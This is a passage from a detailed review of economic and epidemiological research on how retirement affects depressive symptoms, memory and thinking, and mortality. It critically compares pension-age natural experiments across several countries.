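*Mental health effects of retirement* (Picchio and van Ours, 2020) compares people on either side of the Dutch state pension age. *How retirement can affect mental health* explains that the final version of the study looks at mental health, which the researchers expected to respond to retirement faster than physical health. When a man with a partner retired, both partners' mental health improved, but when a woman with a partner retired, neither's changed much. A survey of retirees alone would miss the benefit to men's partners.

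Picchio and van Ours found no effect of retirement on single people. Their working paper (2019), released a few months earlier, reported that single men's mental health got worse, but the published abstract does not mention this.

Other studies do not settle whether having a partner matters. In the 20-country study, people who lived alone had more symptoms than those who lived with others (an average of 2.4 against 1.9 at the start), but retirement changed the two groups' scores by similar amounts. Heller-Sahlgren found some evidence of the opposite of the Dutch pattern, with later harm only among people who had a partner. He warned, however, that few single people in his sample had retired because of the pension age. Much of this disagreement is probably due to the small number of single people in the samples. The studies also define the groups differently. For example, a widower who lives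 with his daughter is single but does not live alone.

From 2010 the British government raised women's state pension age, by up to six years for the youngest. Vo and Phu-Duyen report that Carrino, Glaser and Avendano (2020) found a higher probability of depressive symptoms as a result. This fits the idea that retirement brings relief, but it does not isolate the effect of retirement, because the women also lost years of pension payments and had to change their plans. Heller-Sahlgren cites research suggesting that pension reforms can harm people's mental health before they retire.

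An earlier pension does not always help people in hard jobs. Vo and Phu-Duyen cite a Swiss study in which construction workers reported 54% more health problems after their retirement age was lowered.

### Whether the gains last

Some researchers call the early part of retirement a honeymoon, when people enjoy their free time before the novelty fades. Psychologists' more general idea of a "hedonic treadmill" is that people adapt to both good and bad events and return to their usual level of wellbeing. If retirement works this way, we can infer little about wellbeing over the next twenty years from the improvement in the first two.

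Vo and Phu-Duyen estimated the effects of retirement at two-year intervals before and after it happened. People who would retire within two years already scored 0.31 points lower on the EURO-D depression scale than other workers, and retirement itself lowered scores by a further 0.17. People's mood may improve as retirement approaches, in which case comparisons at the pension age understate the benefit. But Maddock and colleagues, using much of the same survey data, found almost no change in the two years before retirement.

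After retirement, Vo and Phu-Duyen found no significant effect of having retired two, four or six years earlier, and concluded that the benefit had disappeared within two years. Their estimates point to a different conclusion. In the example they give of how they coded their data, a person who retired four years ago counts as retired now, as retired two years ago and as retired four years ago, so the three effects have to be added together:

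> −0.305 + 0.045 − 0.025 = −0.285

The effects of past retirement are close to zero because little changed after the initial fall. Adding the last of these effects, −0.017, brings the total to about −0.30 after six years. If the researchers coded all their data as in the example, their model implies a lasting benefit.

It is also unclear whether the gain in purpose in the American results shrinks over time. The estimate falls from 0.37 SD in the first four years to 0.20 SD in the next four, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

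The evidence for serious later harm comes mainly from Heller-Sahlgren, and longer-run data from the same survey do not support an effect as large as his. Even if retirement caused all of the later rise that Maddock and colleagues observed, people would score only about 0.2 points higher six years after retiring than when they stopped work. That is roughly an eighth of Heller-Sahlgren's lowest main estimate, 1.70 points. All three European studies use the same survey, so their disagreement probably reflects their methods more than the people they studied. Vo and Phu-Duyen also cite Fleischmann, who found in British data that mental health improved before retirement and rose steeply just after it, but was no better in the long term.

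On balance, retirement at a pension age seems to reduce depressive symptoms slightly at first. This benefit plausibly fades later (a "honeymoon" effect), but researchers have not ruled out a lasting benefit or a small harm that grows.

Following people for about ten years after retirement could show whether their symptoms level off or keep getting worse. Four years is too short because, on Maddock and colleagues' figures, scores are back at their starting point by then in either case. By the tenth year, people who had levelled off would still be at that point, while people whose symptoms had kept rising by 0.09 points a year would be almost 0.6 points above it. Researchers would also need to interview people every year around retirement. The European survey's two-year gaps can barely capture a two-year honeymoon, and the American questions about purpose, asked every four years, are too far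 apart.

Because symptoms change with age, a longer follow-up would also need to compare people of the same age who had retired at different times because of a rule. The British reform offers such a comparison. If all the women stopped work at their pension age, some would have been retired for ten years at 70 and others for only four. The first group reached 70 several years before the second, so researchers would have to allow for events in between, perhaps by comparing the women with men of the same ages, whose pension age changed much less.

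The sample would also have to be large. Yemiscigil and colleagues' estimate for people who had been retired for four to eight years has a margin of error of ±0.35 SD. They would have needed about three times as many participants to distinguish a gain of 0.20 SD from zero.

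## Effects of retirement on memory and thinking

The evidence on memory is more mixed than the evidence on mood. Economists' estimates range from a severe loss to a substantial gain, depending on the pension rule and the comparison they use. The largest estimated losses come from comparing countries with different pension ages, and differences in schooling explain much of that apparent harm. But a recent German study that avoids this problem still found that women's memory and mental speed suffered in retirement, even as their health improved.

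### The "use it or lose it" hypothesis

According to the "use it or lose it" hypothesis, mental abilities fade faster when people don't exercise them. A job makes people remember instructions, solve problems and deal with colleagues whether they feel like it or not. Retirees have to choose to replace this exercise, for example by playing bridge or learning a language.

If retirement harms cognition, the harm should show up mainly in fluid intelligence (speed, memory and reasoning on new problems). Crystallized intelligence (accumulated knowledge and vocabulary) is more durable. *Mental Retirement* (Rohwedder and Willis, 2009) cites American test data in which fluid intelligence peaks at about age 23 and falls by 0.8 standard deviations by age 60, while crystallized intelligence peaks at 35 and then declines very slowly.

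*The impact of retirement on age related cognitive decline* points out that, under the hypothesis, retirement should harm people in mentally demanding jobs most, because they have the most stimulation to lose. A rival theory, cognitive reserve, holds that demanding work builds up a reserve that protects people after they stop, so retirement should harm these workers least.

The psychologist Timothy Salthouse reviewed the research in 2006 and called the idea that mental exercise slows mental aging "more of an optimistic hope than an empirical reality". He found little sign, for example, that expert chess players' minds age more slowly than amateurs'. Rohwedder and Willis replied that retirement changes a person's daily life far more than a crossword habit does, so it might affect mental aging even if puzzles do not.

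They also suggested that the harm could begin before retirement. A 50-year-old American who expects to work until 65 has much more reason to keep learning new skills than a 50-year-old Italian who expects to retire at 57. Comparing people just before and just after they retire would miss any loss that began earlier.

### How researchers test memory and thinking

Most of the studies use a word recall test. An interviewer reads out ten common nouns and asks the person to repeat as many as possible, then asks again about five minutes later. The score is the total number of words recalled across both attempts, from 0 to 20. People in their early sixties typically score about 10 or 11, with a standard deviation of a little over three words.

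In a verbal fluency test, people have a limited time to name as many things of one kind as they can, such as animals. The test draws on vocabulary as well as speed. In the Stroop test, people see the names of colours printed in ink of a different colour, and have to name the ink's colour instead of reading the word. This test measures speed and the ability to suppress an automatic response.

Dementia diagnoses matter more to people's lives than any of these scores, but severe impairment usually appears after 65, so a study of people who have just retired will record few cases. Low scores on delayed recall help predict dementia, but a small drop in the average score does not necessarily lead to more cases.

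People who take the same test every two years get better at it with practice, which can hide a real decline unless researchers adjust for the improvement.

### A large loss, and the problem with it

Rohwedder and Willis used 2004 surveys from the United States, England and eleven other European countries. In the United States and Denmark, men in their early sixties were 30 to 35% less likely to work than men in their early fifties. In France and Austria, they were 80 to 90% less likely to. The gap in word recall between the two age groups was about twice as large in the countries where people retired early.

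The researchers reasoned that no government had chosen its pension age because of its citizens' memory scores, so pension ages could serve as an instrument. They compared people aged 60 to 64 across countries. For each extra percentage point of this age group that was eligible for an early pension, the share without paid work was 0.523 points higher and the average score was 0.036 words lower. The ratio gives the effect of going from no retirement to everyone being retired:

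> −0.036 × 100 ÷ 0.523 ≈ −6.9 words

The researchers used data on individuals, and both the early and the full pension age, to estimate that retirement reduced recall by 4.7 words out of 20, or about 1.4 standard deviations. They counted everyone without paid work as retired, including people who had never had a job, because those people also lacked the stimulation of a workplace.

An effect of 1.4 SD is hard to believe. It is nearly twice the average loss of fluid intelligence between ages 20 and 60 in data that Rohwedder and Willis cite, and many retirees in their sample had stopped work only a few years earlier. They acknowledged that the effect was "very large indeed" but argued that their natural experiment was unusually powerful.

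Bingley and Martinello (2013), in *Mental retirement and schooling*, found a simpler explanation. Pension ages and years of schooling both differ between countries and between men and women, and the two are correlated. People with more schooling also do better on memory tests in old age. To see how this makes pension age an invalid instrument, suppose that retirement has no effect on memory and that each year of schooling adds half a word to a person's score.

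| People aged 60 to 64 | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Pension age | 60 | 65 |
| Average years of schooling | 8 | 12 |
| Share not working | 80% | 40% |
| Average words recalled | 9 | 11 |

A researcher who uses the pension age as an instrument divides the difference in words by the difference in the share not working. The resulting estimate is −2 divided by 0.4, or −5 words, although the true effect is zero. Four years of schooling explain the whole two-word difference, and dividing by 0.4 makes it two and a half times as large.

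The pension age in country A did not cause anyone to leave school early, but an instrument fails whenever it is correlated with something else that affects the outcome, even if neither causes the other. Comparing people with equal schooling fixes the problem here. People with ten years of schooling recall ten words in both countries, so the estimate becomes 0 divided by 0.4, or zero, which is correct.

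Bingley and Martinello repeated the original analysis and found a loss of 5.6 words. Fonseca, Kapteyn and Zamarro (2016) report in *Retirement and Cognitive Function* that the loss fell to 3.0 words when Bingley and Martinello took schooling into account. Schooling therefore explained almost half of the effect. The remaining loss is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is still suspiciously large, and countries differ in many ways besides schooling.

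Fonseca and colleagues accounted for all lasting differences between countries by comparing people only with others in their own country. When they did this with surveys from 13 countries between 2004 and 2012, most of the estimated harm from retirement disappeared. The remaining effects were mostly small and often statistically insignificant.

This is strong evidence against a loss of four or five words, but weaker evidence that retirement does no harm, because comparisons around one country's pension age can miss a slow decline. Rohwedder and Willis raised this objection to an earlier study of the same kind, which found no effect in Europe.

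### American evidence for and against

Bonsang, Adam and Perelman (2012), in *Does retirement affect cognitive functioning?*, followed Americans over time instead of comparing countries. They used the ages at which people can claim Social Security as their instrument. Because they compared each person's scores over time, differences in schooling could not distort the result in the same way. They found that retirement lowered word recall by about one word, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

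This is the best of the early evidence for harm, but it depends on separating the effect of retirement from that of age. All Americans become eligible for Social Security at 62, so researchers have to assume how people's memory would have changed at that age if they had kept working. When Bonsang and colleagues tried other assumptions about age, the results were less robust. Most of the drop also came early in retirement, which does not quite fit the idea that minds decline gradually from lack of use.

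Coe and colleagues used the same American survey, but they estimated the effect of each additional year of retirement using employers' early-retirement offers as the instrument. In a simple comparison, white-collar men recalled 0.04 fewer words for every year they had been retired. The instrumental-variable estimate was a gain of 0.005 words a year, practically zero, with a margin of error of about 0.12 words in either direction. A loss of more than about 0.04 standard deviations a year is therefore unlikely for these men.

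Among blue-collar men, each year of retirement appeared to increase recall by 0.38 words. This fits the idea that people in monotonous or exhausting jobs have less stimulation to lose. But the size of the gain is doubtful. White-collar men in the study recalled only 1.7 more words than blue-collar men on average, and five years of retirement would add about two. Few blue-collar men had received an offer, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.7 words a year.

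European results vary just as much. Fonseca and colleagues describe two studies that used the same survey of older Europeans. Both used pension ages as instruments and compared people over time, but one found that each year of retirement reduced word recall by 0.20 words, while the other found that it increased recall by 0.39 words. The studies used different samples and measured time in retirement differently, and the one that found a gain also adjusted for the effect of practice on test scores. Because choices like these can reverse the sign of the result, a single estimate from this survey deserves little weight.

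### A gain in 19 countries and a loss in Germany

Two recent studies are more sophisticated, but their results conflict. *Heterogeneity in the association between retirement and cognitive function* (Sato, Noguchi and Inoue, 2025) combined American, English and European surveys. *Retirement and cognitive abilities* (Bergschneider, Kottmann and colleagues, 2026) studied a German reform that abolished an early pension for women. Women born in 1951 or earlier could claim it at 60, while younger women had to wait until at least 63 for a pension.

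| | Sato and colleagues | Bergschneider and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | Men and women in 19 countries, aged 50 to 80 | German women aged 63 to 67 |
| Instrument | Early and full pension ages | Date of birth |
| Comparison | Retired or still working | More or fewer years retired |
| Tests | Word recall | Word recall, verbal fluency and Stroop |
| Main result | +0.42 SD | −0.13 SD per year (fluid intelligence) |

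Sato and colleagues studied people who were working in 2014 or 2015, recorded who had retired two years later, and tested everyone's memory two years after that. In an ordinary regression, retirees recalled 0.01 fewer words than workers, effectively no difference. With pension ages as instruments, the standard method gave a gain of 0.96 words. Their preferred method gave a gain of 1.35 words, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 2.38. This method uses machine learning to find people for whom retirement seems to have similar effects, and accounts for 60 characteristics, including education and earlier memory scores.

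They attribute the contrast to selection, since people in worse health retire sooner. This is possible, but the selection would have to be unusual. The ordinary regression already adjusted for people's health and memory before they retired, and workers and retirees both recalled 0.2 fewer words at the end of the study than at the start. If retirement added more than a word for everyone who retired, then without it they would have declined much more than workers with similar earlier health and memory. Alternatively, people who retired because they reached the pension age may have gained while other retirees lost, or the instrument may be biased.

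The schooling problem probably did not cause such a bias, because it makes retirement look harmful, and Sato and colleagues found a benefit. However, their estimate still relies partly on differences between countries. If memory scores happened to hold up better over those years in countries where more of the sample had reached pension age, the difference would be wrongly attributed to retirement. A statistical test found no conflict between the estimates based on the two pension ages, but it could not detect a bias that affected both in the same way.

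In Germany, each additional year of retirement lowered fluid intelligence by about 0.13 SD, so three additional years would lower it by 0.39 SD. Three years is the most that the reform could delay retirement for a woman who retired as early as she was allowed to. The loss over three years is almost the same size as the gain in the 19 countries.

Crystallized intelligence did not change significantly, which fits the idea that disuse affects speed and memory before knowledge. But *Effects of Retirement on Cognitive Functioning*, an earlier version of the German study, estimated a loss of 0.12 SD a year for fluid intelligence and a statistically insignificant loss of 0.06 SD for crystallized intelligence. Since the second estimate is still half as large as the first, its insignificance is only weak evidence that knowledge was spared. Diagnoses of cognitive disorders did not change either, though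 women of 63 to 67 are too young for this to be very reassuring.

### Whether both results could be right

Suppose that retirement immediately improves people's fluid abilities, perhaps because they sleep better and feel less stress, and that these abilities then decline by 0.13 SD a year. Researchers who compare retirees with workers soon after retirement would see the improvement, but those who compare women retired for five years with women retired for two would see only the yearly decline, because both groups have already had the initial improvement.

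These two results are hard to reconcile, however. Sato and colleagues tested people two to four years after they retired. At the German rate of decline, their scores would have fallen by 0.26 to 0.52 SD by then. To leave a net gain of 0.42 SD, the initial rise would have to be 0.7 to 0.9 SD, or two to three extra words. No study has found an initial rise that large, and Bonsang and colleagues found an early drop. The results are easier to reconcile if the true gain in the 19 countries was near the bottom of its confidence interval, at 0.1 SD, because an initial rise of about 0.4 to 0.6 SD would then be enough.

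Differences between the people studied also make the two results harder to reconcile. The abolished German pension was open only to women with long work histories, and Geyer, Lorenz and colleagues argue that this requirement selected healthy workers. In the 19-country study, the people with the largest estimated gains were more often female, healthy, and in clerical or professional jobs. The German women should therefore have been among those who benefited most.

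Sato and colleagues' pattern is also the opposite of what Coe and colleagues found in American men, where only blue-collar workers gained. Nor does it fit the "use it or lose it" hypothesis, which implies that professionals stand to lose the most by retiring. Sato and colleagues suggest the pattern arises because richer and better-educated retirees can afford to spend more on staying healthy. They describe this part of their analysis as exploratory, and it can't separate the effects of education from those of occupation.

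Some of the disagreement could come from the choice of tests. *Retirement and cognitive development* followed the same people over time and found that retirees lost more processing speed than people who kept working, but less cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks. Each difference was equivalent to five or six years of ageing. If only one of these abilities had been tested, the choice would have determined whether retirees appeared to decline faster or slower than workers. But both of the recent studies used word recall, so the choice of test can explain only part of the gap between them.

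The instruments probably matter more. The German researchers compared women in one country who were close in age and differed mainly in whether they were born before or after the end of 1951, so they did not have to assume anything about how Germans differ from Danes or Greeks. The reform kept many of the younger women at work, but it also took up to three years of pension payments from them. The Dutch reform showed that losing pension payments can harm people's mental health by itself. But worry about money would probably lower the younger women's test scores, and they did better than the women who had retired earlier.

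The German loss is therefore the more convincing of the two results, at least for women in their sixties who had worked for most of their lives. The estimate covers only a few years and should not be extrapolated far beyond them. A loss of 0.13 SD a year would add up to 2.6 SD over twenty years of retirement, which would leave an average person scoring below 99% of their former peers. The decline must slow at some point, but the study cannot show when.

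The German result does not establish a general rule. The American white-collar men had no detectable loss, and their results rule out a decline as fast as the German one. The results may differ because retirement affects men and women differently, or because the German women's jobs were more stimulating than their lives at home. The two samples also took different tests, apart from word recall.

### Better health and worse memory

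The German women who retired earlier received fewer diagnoses of high blood pressure, depression and sleep problems. All three are risk factors for dementia, so avoiding them should, if anything, have helped the women's thinking. Bergschneider and colleagues infer that illness did not cause the decline in fluid intelligence, and that the women may have had less to think about after they left work. The researchers cannot confirm the second explanation because they had test scores and medical records but no direct measure of how mentally active the women were.

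Some of the missing evidence comes from a very different population, in rural China. In 2009 the country began to introduce a rural pension, paid from age 60, and communities joined at different times over the next four years. Nikolov and Adelman (2020), in *Pension Policies, Retirement and Human Capital Depreciation in Late Adulthood*, compared people above and below 60, in communities that had joined and communities that had not, before and after the scheme arrived. This comparison cancels out anything that affected all older people or everyone in one community.

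After about four years of access to the pension, people over 60 scored 0.12 SD lower on word recall, or about 5% of the average score. The loss was greatest in delayed recall. Their sleep and diet improved, but they volunteered less, saw other people less and did fewer activities that required thought. Nikolov and Adelman conclude that the loss of mental and social activity probably outweighed the benefits of better sleep and diet.

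Spread over four years, the Chinese loss is only 0.03 SD a year, less than a quarter of the German figure. The two figures are not directly comparable because the Chinese one is an average over everyone the scheme covered, including people who kept working as before. The loss among those who stopped could therefore be considerably larger. Some people may have only reduced their hours. The pension also gave people more money, which could have changed their lives in ways unrelated to work. The evidence on sleep, diet and social life shows what changed alongside memory, but not how much each change contributed to the memory loss.

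Given the German and Chinese results, it is risky to treat good health as a sign that retirement is going well in every respect. Judging by doctors' records, the German women would have seemed better off for having stopped work early. Only a memory or speed test would have shown the cognitive decline. If that decline comes from inactivity and not from illness, though, people could in principle avoid it by finding other activities as demanding as a job.

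### How the findings vary with study design

*Retirement and Cognitive Function in Later Life* (White, Arp and Coe, 2025) is a systematic review of 62 studies, selected from more than 5,000 search results. Most found that retirement either had no effect on cognition or harmed it. A few found benefits among people leaving manual work or skilled trades.

When presenting the review, Coe (2025) compared the strengths and weaknesses of each type of design. Correlational studies follow people over a long time and use many measures, including dementia, but have a high risk of bias. Studies that use pension rules have a lower risk of bias, but they use fewer tests and often look for a single shift in scores around retirement, so they are poorly suited to detecting a slow decline.

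Coe counted 28 studies in which delaying retirement benefited cognition and four in which it did not. She concluded that both types of research support the "use it or lose it" hypothesis, and that support for cognitive reserve is mixed. The count makes the evidence look more independent than it is, because many of the studies analyse the same few surveys. Several also use the pension-age instruments that Bingley and Martinello criticised, and agreement among studies that share a flaw adds little evidence.

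Two of Coe's recommendations address the main weaknesses. She advises researchers to measure how many years people have been retired, since the effects may build up, and to control for education, sex and age. The German study measures years in retirement, and comparing women born close together largely controls for the other factors.

Coe also says more research is needed on retirement unconnected with pension ages and on the difference between voluntary and forced retirement. Some economists have begun to look beyond pensions. *Increasing Employment in Pre-Retirement Years Slows Cognitive Decline* (Naked Capitalism, 2026) studies local changes in the demand for American workers, and *Effect of Retirement on Cognition* (Mosca and Wright, 2018) uses the former Irish rule that made many women give up their jobs when they married.

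## Effects of retirement on mortality

Economists disagree more about retirement's effect on mortality than about its effect on memory. They have found that stopping work caused men in the United States and Austria to die sooner, but that in Spain a pension rule that kept people at work shortened their lives. In Norway and France, changes to pension rules had no detectable effect on deaths.

Few people in their early sixties die in any given year, so researchers need very large samples to study mortality. Selection bias is also severe, because the illnesses that kill people often force them to stop working first.

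### Why early retirees die younger

*Age at retirement and long term survival of an industrial population* (Tsai, Wendt et al., 2005) followed former employees of Shell Oil in the United States who had retired at 55, 60 or 65. Among those still alive at 65, people who had retired at 55 had a 37% higher death rate than people who had retired at 65, after adjustment for sex, job grade and the year they entered the study. People who had retired at 60 died at about the same rate as those who had retired at 65.

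The deaths before 65 suggest that illness distorted the comparison. Of the 1,439 people who retired at 55, 9.5% died within ten years, compared with 6.4% of the 15,543 who were still working at 55. After adjustment, the early retirees' death rate was 89% higher. Some of them had presumably retired because they were already ill, but the researchers had no data on why anyone retired. They tried to limit the problem by starting their main comparison at 65, when many people who had retired with a fatal illness would already have died. That helps with cancer, but someone who retires at 55 because of heart disease may not die of it until 70.

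Tsai and colleagues concluded that early retirement was not associated with better survival, contrary to a widespread belief that it prolongs life. Selection weakens this conclusion, because people who were already ill may have lived longer by retiring early than they would have by working on, and still died sooner than colleagues who retired later.

Asking people why they retired only partly separates the effect of retirement from the effect of poor health. *Association of retirement age with mortality* covers 1,934 Americans who said health was not an important reason for their retirement. Among them, retiring a year later was associated with an 11% lower risk of death. But someone who keeps working until 70 probably has more stamina than someone who stops at 62, even if neither has a diagnosed illness.

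Past working conditions may also distort estimates of how retirement affects mortality. *Retirement age does not modify the association of prior working conditions* followed 13,378 French workers for 15 years after the statutory retirement age. Those who had worked in bad conditions died at higher rates. After the researchers adjusted for working conditions, social position and earlier health, retirement age made no difference to mortality.

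### Deaths at 62 in the United States

About 31% of Americans claim Social Security as soon as they become eligible at 62. *The Mortality Effects of Retirement* (Fitzpatrick and Moore, 2016) uses death certificates for everyone born between 1921 and 1948 who died in the United States around that age. The certificates give exact dates of birth and death, so the researchers could count deaths by month of age and look for a jump at 62.

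Men's deaths rose by about 2% in the month they turned 62, with estimates ranging from 1.9% to 2.4% across five versions of the analysis. The researchers checked every month of age from 57 to 67 and found no other jump as large. Nothing similar happened at 61 or 63, so birthdays don't explain the rise. The rise remained, though it was measured less precisely, when they left out the three months on either side of 62, so it did not just reflect a few deaths shifting by a week or two.

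Most men did not change whether they worked at 62. In a separate survey, the share of men who were retired jumped by 10.9 percentage points at that age, and the share working for pay fell by 8.2 points. Fitzpatrick and Moore divided the rise in deaths by each of these numbers:

> 1.9% ÷ 0.109 ≈ 17%
>
> 1.9% ÷ 0.082 ≈ 23%

The claim that retiring raises a man's risk of death by roughly 20% comes from Fitzpatrick and Moore (2018). The published abstract omits that estimate and includes only a much better supported one, a 2% rise in male mortality just after age 62.

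The division assumes that all the extra deaths were among men who stopped work at 62. But about twice as many men claimed a pension at that age as stopped work, and the pension might have affected them in other ways. If half of the extra deaths were among men who claimed a pension without changing whether they worked, the effect of stopping work would be about 10%.

To test this, Fitzpatrick and Moore compared 14 groups: women, and 13 groups of men defined by marital status, schooling and race. Deaths rose most in the groups where the largest share of people stopped work. For example, deaths rose about 4% among unmarried men and about 1% among married men. The researchers found no such relationship with the share of each group that claimed a pension, and neither health insurance coverage nor household income changed noticeably at 62. Stopping work is therefore the most likely cause. However,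 14 groups is a small sample, and unmarried men differ from married men in other ways besides how often they retire at 62.

The 20% also measures the extra deaths against the average man's risk of dying, rather than the risk of the men who stopped work. Men who still have a job at 61 are probably healthier than average, because many sick men have already left. If their risk was half the average before they stopped, the same number of extra deaths would raise it by about 40%.

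How much life these men lost depends on how long the extra risk lasted. Fitzpatrick and Moore calculate that a 20% increase in risk would shorten their life expectancy by about three months if it lasted until 66, and by about a year and a half if it lasted for the rest of their lives. They could not measure how long the increase lasted, because other rules take effect at 65. Much of the rise came from lung cancer and chronic lung disease, which take years to develop, so retirement probably hastened the deaths of men who were already ill. If some of those men had little time left anyway, the loss of life would be smaller than Fitzpatrick and Moore calculated.

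The American data can't show whether retirement affects women's mortality in the same way as men's. Women claimed pensions at 62 about as often as men, but hardly any of them stopped work at that age. The estimated rise in deaths was smaller for women than for men, and it varied with the estimation method.

### Earlier exit in Austria

*Fatal Attraction?* (Kuhn, Staubli and colleagues, 2020) studies a change in Austrian unemployment insurance that allowed some older workers to leave the labour force three years early. It compares them with similar workers who were not eligible. Eligible men retired 5.5 months earlier on average, and eligible women 8.5 months earlier.

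Kuhn and colleagues used eligibility as the instrument and found that each full year of earlier retirement raised men's risk of premature death by 5.5% and shortened their lives by 2.2 months. An often-quoted estimate of 13% comes from a 2010 draft. They found no significant effect for women. This Austrian result is better evidence of a sex difference than the American one, because the women changed their retirement dates by more than the men did.

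How these men left work may matter as much as when they left. They were unemployed before they received a pension, and Bellés-Obrero and colleagues think the lasting harm of unemployment probably caused the deaths. If so, the Austrian result is a poor guide to what happens when someone moves straight from a job to a pension.

### Later exit in Spain

When Spain created its modern pension system in 1967, it still let people who had paid their first social security contribution before 1 January 1967 claim a reduced pension at 60. Anyone who started contributing later had to wait until 65, unless they lost their job or qualified for one of a few exceptions. The government published the cutoff date only after it had passed, so nobody could have started work earlier in order to qualify.

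Bellés-Obrero and colleagues compared 40,737 people who made their first contribution in 1966 or 1967. All were born in the 1940s, so the rule began to affect them more than thirty years after it was made. Those who started in 1967 left their last job about four months later than those who started in 1966. They were also 0.9 percentage points more likely to die between the ages of 60 and 69, an 11% increase on a base of about 8%.

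In a simple comparison of the same people, those who worked longer were less likely to die, as at Shell. With the 1967 rule as the instrument, each extra year of work instead raised the probability of dying between 60 and 69 by 2.5 percentage points, or 32%.

An effect of this size takes some believing. Four months is an average over many people who retired when they would have anyway and a few who waited much longer. The clearest change was that the share leaving work at 65 rose by 6.5 percentage points. If those people account for the whole delay, each worked about five years longer:

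> 0.33 years ÷ 0.065 ≈ 5 years

If each extra year of work adds 2.5 percentage points, five extra years would raise a person's probability of dying in their sixties from about 8% to about 20%. This harm would be far larger than the one Fitzpatrick and Moore attribute to stopping work. The new rule may also have hurt people in other ways, such as by making them spend years dreading a job they could no longer leave.

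The researchers tested their comparison in several ways. Made-up cutoff dates after 1967 produced effects close to zero, and the two groups had similar careers in their thirties. Some people recorded as starting in 1967 retired at 60, which was legally impossible, so their records must contain errors. Removing people with doubtful records roughly doubled both the estimated delay in retirement and the estimated rise in deaths, so the effect per year of work stayed about the same.

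It is harder to dismiss the finding that people who had started work in 1967 were 3.8 percentage points more likely to hold a low-skilled job between the ages of 45 and 55. The prospect of a later pension may have changed their careers, or the two groups may have differed in ways the records don't show, such as schooling. Bellés-Obrero and colleagues got similar results when they compared people who had started work at the same age, which makes schooling a less likely explanation.

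### Hard jobs and partial retirement

The deaths in Spain were concentrated among people with hard jobs. The table shows the estimated effect of working one more year on the probability of dying between the ages of 60 and 69.

| Last job or career | Effect of one more year of work |
|---|---|
| Industries with many accidents | +4.3 points |
| Industries with few accidents | No detectable effect |
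| Low-skilled occupations | +4.2 points |
| Other occupations | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| High mental and social stress | +2.8 points |
| Low mental and social stress | +1.4 points |
| Under 33 years employed | +4.4 points |
| 33 years or more employed | +0.6 points (not significant) |

People in the safer industries delayed their exit by nearly twice as long as people in the dangerous ones, yet their death rates did not change. This is hard to explain if the rise in deaths came from a general difference between people who started in 1966 and those who started in 1967. The comparison by skill is less reliable, because the rule seems to have affected who ended up in low-skilled work. The difference by stress could easily be due to chance.

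The last two rows of the table concern partial retirement. From 2002, Spaniards aged 60 or over could work fewer hours while drawing part of their pension. To qualify, they needed at least 33 years of contributions, six years with the same employer and that employer's consent. For people who had worked long enough to qualify, leaving work later had almost no effect on deaths.

Bellés-Obrero and colleagues checked whether better health among people with long, steady careers could explain the difference between the two sides of the 33-year line. They compared people with longer and shorter careers on the same side of the line. Working another year seemed about equally harmful to people with 17 to 25 years of employment and those with 26 to 32, and about equally harmless to those with 33 to 37 years and those with 38 to 42. If longer careers were generally protective, the harm should have declined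 gradually with career length instead of dropping abruptly at 33 years, although the estimates for short careers are imprecise.

Among people who qualified, losing early retirement raised the share who took a partial pension by 4.1 percentage points. This small increase does not rule out that partial retirement prevented many deaths, because the 1967 rule changed the plans of only a small minority, and partial retirement could have replaced the lost early pension for a good part of them.

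### Men and women after Spain's 2011 reform

In 2011 Spain decided to raise its normal pension age gradually from 65 to 67, but people with long contribution records could still retire at 65. *Delaying Retirement, Reshaping Exits, and the Gender Mortality Gap* (Jiménez-Martín, 2026) compared people with shorter and longer records, before and after the change. Among men with shorter records, the probability of dying between 60 and 67 rose by 1.59 percentage points relative to men with longer records. The rise for women was 0.79 points, which was not significant at the 5% level.

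Yet the men had delayed retirement by only about three months, and the women by ten. If each month of extra work did the same harm to both, the women's rise would have been about three times the men's instead of half as large.

Jiménez-Martín offers three explanations. More of the affected men than women worked in construction, mining and other physically demanding industries. The women who were still working in their sixties may have been unusually healthy, because many women in poor health had already left on disability pensions. And men of this age already have a higher death rate than women, so the same proportional increase adds more percentage points.

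The third explanation is enough to remove the puzzle, because the data do not establish that men suffered more than women. Before the reform, about 8.7% of men and 2.7% of women in the affected group died between 60 and 67. Without adjustment for people's careers, deaths rose by 1.10 percentage points among the men and 0.88 points among the women. Those are increases of about 13% and 32%, so the proportional rise was larger for women. The adjusted estimates are 1.59 points for men and 0.79 for women, but the 0.8-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way.

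The evidence that the reform increased deaths is weak. Jiménez-Martín also tested whether deaths rose more among people whose pension age had risen further, and found no sign of it, a result he calls "a precisely estimated null". When he compared the groups one birth year at a time, the average effect was again close to zero. Men with shorter records were also already dying more often than other men before the reform.

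He then estimated that, for men and women together, the extra months of work could explain about 0.05 percentage points of the 0.62-point rise in mortality. That is less than a tenth, so most of the rise must have had another cause. He rules out losses of pension wealth because they were similar in the two groups. A plausible remaining explanation is that the health of people with short and long careers was changing at different rates. The 1967 rule gives much better evidence that staying at work can increase mortality.

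### Results from other countries

Bellés-Obrero and colleagues review similar research elsewhere, most of which found either no effect on deaths or a benefit from the change.

| Country | People affected | Change | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | General population | Pension available 2 to 5 years earlier | None by 67, 70, 74 or 77 |
| Netherlands | Male civil servants | Temporary chance to retire earlier | 47% lower within five years |
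| Sweden | Male army officers | Retirement offered at 60 instead of 65 | 26% lower by age 70 |
| Netherlands | Men aged 62 to 65 | Tax cut for people who kept working | 32% lower within five years |
| France | Private-sector workers | Pension reform that delayed retirement | None between 61 and 79 |
| Sweden | Women in local government | Pension age raised from 63 to 65 | No clear effect by 69 |
| Israel | Married men | Lower implicit tax on continued work | None at 65 to 74, higher at 75 to 85 |

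The Norwegian and French results are the most relevant to the average person because they cover broad groups and follow them into their late seventies. The French estimate is also precise, but the estimate for Swedish women is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

The two Dutch results can both be true because they describe different people. Men who retired early lived longer, as did men who kept working for a tax cut, but the first group probably wanted to leave their jobs and the second probably didn't mind theirs. Each policy gave people an extra option, and those who took it seem to have benefited.

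### Why the results conflict

Job type is the most popular explanation. Hard jobs wear people out, so leaving them should save lives, while leaving a pleasant office job might not. The Spanish results fit this well. In Sweden, early retirement most helped officers with low incomes and no college education, and in Israel, working longer most harmed blue-collar men.

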